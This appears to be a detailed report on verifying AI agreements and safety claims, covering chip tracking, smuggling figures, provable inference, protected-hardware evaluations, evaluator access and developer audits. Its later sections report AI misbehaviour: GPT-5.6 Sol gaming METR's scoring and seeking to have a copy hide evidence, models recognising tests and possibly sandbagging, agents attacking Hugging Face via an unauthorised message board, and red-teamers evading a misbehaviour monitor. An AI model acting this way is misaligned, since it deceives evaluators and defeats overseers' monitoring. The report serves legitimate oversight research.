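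A determined government could try to hide a data centre on the seabed. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined this option for a cluster of 100,000 H100s and found power and cooling manageable but maintenance very difficult. Meta's Llama 3 training suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and technicians often fix such faults by unplugging and cleaning cables by hand. Laying the submarine cables could also reveal the site, because only about 60 ships in the world do this work and most are traceable. The researchers therefore consider underground sites and disguised factories more likely hiding places.

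National intelligence agencies can search without the other side's cooperation, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies. But they also note that other countries may find it hard to check the evidence, and that a violator can limit the secret to a small group under surveillance. Hiding a site from satellites may make the secret harder to keep, because it takes specialist contractors who could talk.

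### Checking a chip's location

If the verifier already has a chip on its list, it can check the location remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server:

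maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. With servers in several cities, the verifier can draw a circle around each server and conclude that the chip is somewhere in the area where all the circles overlap.

The result may still be too imprecise for export controls. A 1,000-kilometre circle around Bangkok includes part of southern China, which is a little over 800 kilometres away. A server in Bangkok would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China.

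A fast reply is evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The distance calculation also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would conclude from a 10-millisecond round trip only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The most serious weakness is that an attacker who extracts the chip's key can have a computer next to the server answer for a chip on another continent. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent tampering.

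Even a genuine reply doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it remotely. A chip that doesn't reply may be broken, disconnected or smuggled, so the verifier needs a rule for when to send an inspector.

The method would cost less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers, according to an estimate by Brass and Aarne that Ansari cites.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

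US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act is looser than the location-tracking requirement that some news reports describe. The version a House committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, such as location pings or "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit, and argues that inspections should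 be random or at very short notice. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary could waive some of the rules to protect American competitiveness. The committee vote was 42 to 0, and Eastland's sources say the bill has changed little since.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track the chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

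Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account. In December 2025, Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* described optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas specialist AI cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

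Customers install Fleet Intelligence on their own servers, and it can't switch a chip off. A smuggler has no reason to install it, so someone would notice a stolen chip only by comparing the installations with Nvidia's sales records. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

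### How many chips are missing

Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The public figures come from trade records, criminal cases, construction plans and officials' statements, including one from a senator's office in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. They measure different things:

| Figure | Where it comes from | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
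| $13.4 million of chips, 2022–2025 | Shipments identified by the non-profit C4ADS (Tom's Hardware) | Omits shipments that left no usable record |
| Over $800 million | At least eight networks with deals above $100 million each (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*) | A minimum, based on unspecified reports |
| $2.5 billion of servers | The Super Micro case (Engadget) | An allegation about one network |
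| $4.6 billion of purchases | C4ADS's figure for Megaspeed, a company in Singapore (Tom's Hardware) | Buying is not smuggling; the company denies wrongdoing |
| 115,000 chips | Capacity of data centres under construction in western China (Engadget) | Planned space may stay empty, and other sites may exist |

Nvidia's chief executive says the company has counted every chip it supplied to Megaspeed. US officials believe China has received more than 115,000 smuggled chips, according to Bloomberg's sources. Prosecutors arrested a man in October 2026 over servers containing $300 million worth of chips.

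The Super Micro case alone could account for a large share of the 115,000. At $30,000 per H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 chips, or fewer if it also had to cover the rest of the servers. The power figure gives a similar result, since 100 megawatts can supply roughly 67,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 83,000 H100s would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three and a half days.

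The number of chips with no known owner is larger still. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those may be in ordinary use by companies that nobody has asked about their chips. Still, a million chips is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and about 300 times the number needed for a 90-day training run at the EU's threshold.

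### One large site or many small ones

The signs that reveal a large data centre fade quickly as the site gets smaller:

| H100s | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
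| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the smallest site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and that millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity. They conclude that a verifier could find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them, but that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip limit comes from a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

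This limit is too high to reliably catch training runs at the EU's threshold. The warehouse with 3,250 H100s would use only 3 to 5 megawatts, so satellites might well miss it. They are better at detecting larger runs, because 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take 32,500 chips.

Distributed training could make the sites smaller still. An ordinary training run involves exchanging results once a second, which requires very fast connections inside one building. Newer methods let each site train alone for a while before it exchanges results with the others. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 this way did so once every 38 minutes. If each site sends a full 16-bit copy of a 10-billion-parameter model, an exchange every second needs 160 gigabits per second, while one every 38 minutes needs only about 70 megabits per second, which many home connections can carry. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would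 need about 3 gigabits per second on the slower schedule.

According to Krys and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These are far smaller than frontier models. A 10-billion-parameter model would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, several times more than developers normally use.

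Krys and colleagues consider it unclear how far distributed training can keep up with the frontier, and a successful 10-billion-parameter run doesn't show how much extra compute a much larger one would need. But distribution would have to require a great deal of extra compute to rule out cheating. If it doubled the compute required, a 90-day run equivalent to a 10²⁵ FLOP run in one building would take 6,500 chips, or 65 containers of 100, which a government could afford.

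Anyone hiding 6,500 chips across 65 sites would still have to obtain the chips unnoticed, and using that many sites would probably involve more people who might talk. Baker and colleagues therefore expect chip tracking and whistleblowers to remain useful when satellites and inspections no longer work.

### Whether the window is closing

Registries and location checks are practical largely because so few companies make advanced chips. Ansari argues that this advantage will last only for a limited time. New security hardware could take up to eight years to spread, and by then there may be chipmakers that nobody can compel to include it. Ansari also warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

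Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried about chip manufacturing than about hidden data centres, where they expect detection to fail first. They think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years and that secret factories for frontier chips are currently infeasible. Even if such factories became possible, they would be easier to find than the small data centres they supplied.

China's progress in chipmaking is the main uncertainty. Ansari cites one analyst who puts China generations behind in key areas and another who finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. Nvidia says Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle its chips because Huawei's have improved, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in weaker export controls. Strict controls may speed up China's efforts, according to a game-theoretic study that Ansari reviews.

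The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because "the coming years" could end before Ansari's eight years are up. The answer also depends on the mechanism. A registry doesn't need new chips, so governments could start one while production is still concentrated, though each year of delay adds more chips to trace later. A closing window would affect on-chip counters and FlexHEG much more.

Baker and colleagues don't expect any scheme to hold a fixed limit on compute forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to oversee the newest systems while society prepares defences against what those systems can do. If the defences needed more time, governments could slow the growth in computing power by restricting chip production. This would be costly, but easier while there are few factories.

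## Checking the results of safety tests

A verifier who had found every data centre in the world would still not know whether the models inside them are dangerous. For that, developers mostly point to safety tests. "The model passed" is a short sentence, but it makes four claims:

- The tested model is the one that customers use.
- The test ran the way the developer describes.
- The testers pushed the model hard enough to show what it can do.
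- The score supports the conclusion that the model is safe to release.

Cryptography and protected hardware can help a good deal with the first two. The third depends mostly on how much access the developer gives to evaluators, and the fourth on what the test really measures.

### Whether customers get the tested model

A hash of the weights can establish whether customers are getting the model that was tested, if someone the verifier trusts can compute it on the servers that answer customers. Otherwise, someone with access to the weights can rerun a sample of prompts and compare the answers. A cryptographic proof would let customers check for themselves, but older proof systems took minutes or more per token. Two prototypes from November 2026 are much faster.

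Anthropic published the first, FlashProve, on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the provider first commits to its weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. It can then prove that the committed model produced a particular reply. The customer downloads the commitment and a 19-megabyte proof, then checks the proof on an ordinary processor in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights.

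Anthropic tested this system on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. On one H100 GPU, it proved about 110 tokens per second, or 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. Proving still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text.

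A provider doesn't have to prove every reply, though. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the provider answer immediately and prove a reply later, when a customer or auditor challenges it. Even if a proof takes 94 times the usual GPU time, proving one request in a thousand would add about 9% to the total.

FlashProve has serious limits. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of text, and by default it checks only one generated token per request. Its proofs cover only a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the top-scoring token, because ordinary rounding errors vary from machine to machine. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version at every position. A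 provider would therefore have to serve that version, and evaluators would have to test it. Anthropic has not announced any use of FlashProve in its Claude services.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system that proves whole replies, including the random choices and where the reply stops. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from an open model with 32 billion parameters, 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, so about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Solberg intends it for auditors of open models. Whole-number arithmetic also makes models slightly worse. Two of the models Solberg tested lost 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points on two standard benchmarks.

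The released product can differ from the one evaluators tested even if the weights are the same. For example, giving the model web search after the test changes what it can do without changing the hash of its weights. The weights may also change during testing, since developers often keep training until shortly before release. In that case, evaluators need the hash of the final version and enough time to repeat the most important tests on it.

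### Tests inside protected hardware

A developer doesn't want to give an evaluator the weights. An evaluator doesn't want to give the developer the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in a trusted execution environment that neither side can look into:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
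2. The protected environment starts up and attests to its software, and both sides check the attestation.
3. The developer sends the weights, and the evaluator sends the program and the questions. Both encrypt their files so that only the protected environment can read them.
4. The environment hashes everything it has received and runs the test. It isolates the test from the software that signs the result, in case either side has hidden something harmful in its files.
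5. It releases one overall result, with a signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
6. Customers can later use the model in a similar environment, which stops if the hash of the weights doesn't match the log.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on four processor cores rented from Amazon. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks at 1.84 tokens per second, while a GPU running the uncompressed model generated 202. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The 21.7-times overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report is, by their own prices, the ratio between an unprotected processor and the GPU.

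Confidential computing on AI chips should remove most of this overhead, since it slowed a large model by only a few percent on a single B200 server. The prototype's other weakness was that it used a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge benchmark correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A similar loss in a test of dangerous skills would make the full model look safer than it is. The protocol can prove that the compressed copy came from the full model, but not that the two are equally capable.

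Both sides also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. A server's owner may be able to forge its attestations, so the test should run on a machine that the developer doesn't control.

### Proofs of a benchmark score

South and colleagues produce a verifiable score without protected hardware. The developer runs the benchmark, creates a zero-knowledge proof for every answer and publishes the proofs with a hash of the weights. Anyone can then confirm that one fixed model gave all the answers. The developer can also publish the answers, which lets outsiders mark them again or look for bias. Alternatively, it can keep them private and use a further proof to show that they add up to the claimed score.

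The weights stay private, but the proof reveals the general type of model, and the choice of benchmark is public. The developer runs the test itself, so it sees the questions, and a proof can't show that it never trained on them.

The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 parameters. Each token took 2,781 seconds to prove and required a 219-gigabyte key. They said such limits ruled out frontier models at the time. If a model 1.6 million times as large answered 500 multiple-choice questions with one token each, one H100 running FlashProve could prove the answers in less than an hour and a half, as long as each question fit into 1,024 tokens.

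| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits (2025) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times GPU cost in the prototype | Weights, questions and test program |
| South and colleagues (2024) | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Weights, and the answers if the developer wishes |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters | 72–94 times GPU time | Weights |

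A faster kind of proof checks only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a proof in which the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals only those on a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. This check could miss a change outside the path, and the proof discloses the weights along it.

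Many safety tests are too long for any of these proofs. In one test of hacking skills, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, let models use up to 100 million tokens. FlashProve would take ten days on one H100 to prove that many tokens, even if it could handle such long texts. For such tests, protected hardware is more realistic.

### Pushing the model hard enough

A model's score depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, stores its notes and lets it retry after a mistake. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could continue from it. It also cites an AISI test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still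 improving when the budget ran out.

OpenAI recommends reporting such a score as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as the most the model can do. A test in which the model is still improving gives only a lower limit on its abilities, so it can't support a safety claim that the model is unable to do something, which requires an upper limit.

Evaluators can get closer to an upper limit if they can do more than send prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three levels of access. (These are unrelated to Epoch AI's automation levels and to the AI Assurance Levels.)

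| Access level | What evaluators get | Gain in rigour | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use of the model before release, including versions without refusals or safety filters; its written reasoning; basic facts about training data and internal tests; at least 20 business days | Reveals obvious dangers and helps to distinguish refusal from inability | Low, though a malicious evaluator could misuse a model that never refuses |
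| 2 | Also fine-tuning on their own data, token probabilities, control over sampling, the safety filters' responses and details of internal test methods | Draws out hidden skills and gives more precise estimates | Probabilities can reveal details of the model's design; leaked attack methods could help criminals |
| 3 | Also the model's internal values and gradients (the signals that training uses to change weights), full internal test reports and more detail on training data; more than 20 business days | Can expose abilities that prompts miss, including deliberate underperformance | Highest, because an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model |

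Deeper access to a model, such as access to its token probabilities, helps evaluators measure how often it gives rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the probability of every token, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer in a single pass.

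Charnock and colleagues base the 20 business days on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which that is long enough for most evaluations. They believe the three levels match the code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

### What developers have granted

In 2025 outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was at most a quarter of the 20 business days, and usually too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Developers had at times provided parts of Level 2 access, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters to attack. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators getting Level 3 access to a closed model's internals.

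In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's raw reasoning, OpenAI's guide to the harness, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This is roughly the model access in Level 1. METR does not mention fine-tuning or token probabilities, and does not say how much time it had.

OpenAI's May guidance gives more detail on what evaluators should report than on what developers should provide. OpenAI promises advice on getting the best performance from its models, and says METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, have been able to read reasoning traces since GPT-5, but it makes no commitment on fine-tuning, internal values or the length of access. By the January paper's standards, the guidance would improve tests at Level 1 without moving evaluators to Level 2.

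Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or unintentionally pass one company's know-how to a competitor. Details of how testers got around a safety filter would be useful to criminals. Staff have to spend time supervising outsiders, which they may have no experience of doing, and a month of testing can delay a release.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. Evaluators can use many of the deeper methods through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A liaison officer and standard terms would reduce the burden on staff. Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly achievable today.

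Their case for Level 2 is strong because developers have already granted several parts of it. Their case for Level 3 is weaker because nobody has yet tried it with outside evaluators on a closed model. The replies also address leaks better than delay. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period because evaluators need fewer samples, but they don't give anyone time to write new tests.

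Confidentiality can also limit what evaluators tell the public. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR gives a model software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on more of these tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

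The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the range in the second row is so wide. The third result is far beyond the lengths at which METR considers its tasks reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both older models.

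None of the three rules is clearly right for a safety claim. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability, which is more dangerous here than overstating it. Counting cheating as success means treating the ability to find a loophole as the skill being tested, though finding loopholes in software is itself a skill that could do harm. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so anyone repeating the test would need the exact prompts.

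METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but anyone checking it would have to start with those scores.

Proving that METR's test was authentic would not have helped, because a protected environment would have signed an estimate of either 11.3 or 270 hours, depending on the scoring program. METR could see the difference because it checked the model's actions for cheating. Human review similarly cut the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to 6. A scheme like Attestable Audits, which releases only an overall result, would hide the evidence of such problems.

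### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it can, for example because a high score could delay its release. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this by making it clear that good results might lead its developer to remove the skill or block the release. GPT-5.5 still answered at least 99.6% of the questions correctly.

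Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of these samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its behaviour, compared with none in the control samples. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model answered honestly because it had no tendency to sandbag or because it had worked out what the test was for.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if unsafe models can recognise the test. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five is unsafe, safe models always pass, and the test catches 80% of unsafe models. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 5%. If unsafe models recognise the test and it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. Checking that the certificate and score are authentic would not distinguish the two cases, because the certificate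 looks the same and the score is authentic in both.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was easy to see and OpenAI had found and reported it. METR therefore expects that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

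The incidents show that OpenAI's monitoring catches obvious misbehaviour, but they don't show how much subtle misbehaviour it misses. METR says that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors. Finding out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

### Faulty tasks

Flawed tasks can also make test results wrong, even when the model does nothing to distort them. OpenAI's guidance describes broken tasks as common enough to be a standard risk. Some have a wrong answer in the marking scheme or lack a file that the model needs. In others, the marking program checks for details that weren't in the instructions. Coding tasks can instead be too easy, because the project's stored history contains the correct solution and the model only has to find it.

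Unsolvable tasks make a dangerous model look safer. In the invented claim by Example Labs, the retrained model solved 31 of 240 tasks, or 12.9%, which is below the 20% threshold. If 90 of the tasks were impossible, the model solved 31 of the 150 solvable tasks, or 20.7%. The company would then have wrongly concluded that the model was below the threshold, even though the hashes, logs and attestations were all in order.

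Leaked questions usually raise scores, because the model may have learned the answer in training or may find it online. This can cause a false alarm in a test of dangerous skills or a false pass in a test of good behaviour. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or newly written tasks where possible, and to check whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

A checker should therefore ask for the number of refusals, broken tasks and suspected cheating attempts, and for the score under each way of treating them. The people running a protected test could release these figures, but someone would still have to read enough transcripts to produce the counts.

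## Auditing the developer

Even a well-run safety test covers only one model, and the company may be running others, such as internal research versions or versions built for a single customer. An audit covers the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, defines an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to information the public doesn't have. The auditor also compares what the company does with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

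A correct finding about one model can mislead people about the company, even if nobody has changed the model or its tools since the test. Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat can still do harm when software chains many of its actions together. The company may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that store the weights poorly protected. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the service's filters.

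An auditor asks which models staff use internally and who monitors them, whether an intruder could steal or alter the weights, who approved a release and on what evidence, and whether the company's declared projects account for its compute. The answers can be simple facts that no model test would reveal. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

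### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) rates the audit, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off; its written reasoning; written statements from the company and a few interviews | Most of what the company says | $300,000–600,000 |
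| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some access to model internals; samples of training data and logs; compute and decision records; interviews in several departments | That the parts nobody sampled resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring; the right to examine anything | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
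| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, attestation by the hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or has broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates as very uncertain.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that a release followed the written procedure. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company could probably still hide a training run. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between rival governments, where the auditor has to assume that a well-funded opponent will cheat wherever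 it can.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible today. An AAL-3 auditor would have to confirm that the company had done no large undeclared training runs. This requires compute accounting backed by cryptographic evidence, and researchers have so far tested methods for checking training records only on small models. AAL-4 also requires attestation that the chips' owner can't forge. Both levels need institutions that don't exist yet, such as a body that oversees the auditors.

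The paper's tentative dates are early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, if major investment begins soon. The AAL-4 date looks too optimistic, since there is no working prototype yet of attestation that can withstand a hostile owner, and new chips would take years to spread. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits.

### Reviewing a developer's own argument

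Anthropic publishes risk reports, which argue that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is low. METR first reviewed one in October 2025, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

The next review examined the risk of *sabotage* by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions an AI system takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's report covered eight ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company. On 11 February 2026 Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text, including five passages it planned to redact. The team also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

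Anthropic redacted four of the passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR judged that publishing any of the five in full would have a downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one of them. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had two major disagreements with the reasoning. Many of Anthropic's tests used artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as tests. The report also contained little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence an auditor working before release would not have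 had.

The private correspondence settled some of METR's objections. It also showed that Anthropic's experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but thought it slightly more likely that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes. Anthropic revised its report in early March, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

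Much of the evidence on the limits of Opus 4.6 came from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this survey more closely. The survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three people said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

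METR found that one of the five employees had never directly answered the question. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it would use the survey to help rule a capability level in or out, and the key question was in a table about skills "we don't expect to see". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone.

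A review of a developer's argument is limited because the developer chooses which claims and risks to discuss. Reviewers can point out omissions, though these are harder to spot than weak arguments. METR, for example, noted that the sabotage report no longer included the assumption that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale.

METR therefore also did its own risk assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also received private information about how the companies used these models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing.

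### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the agents' behaviour. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

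Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If they had split the 70,000 items and done nothing but read for eight hours a day, each would have had to read about eight items a minute.

They gave much of the reading to AI agents instead, though they acknowledged that the agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said good methods were lacking for understanding what large groups of agents are doing. Future investigators could at least measure how reliable the agents' summaries are by checking a random sample against the originals.

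METR takes no payment from AI companies, so OpenAI presumably did not pay it for the investigation, but OpenAI did decide how long the investigators could stay.

Another kind of engagement tests a company's defences directly. METR's *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, tried to get past the system OpenAI uses to detect misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March. An exercise like this can reveal failures in a monitor that a review of the company's description might miss.

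### Assessors inside the companies

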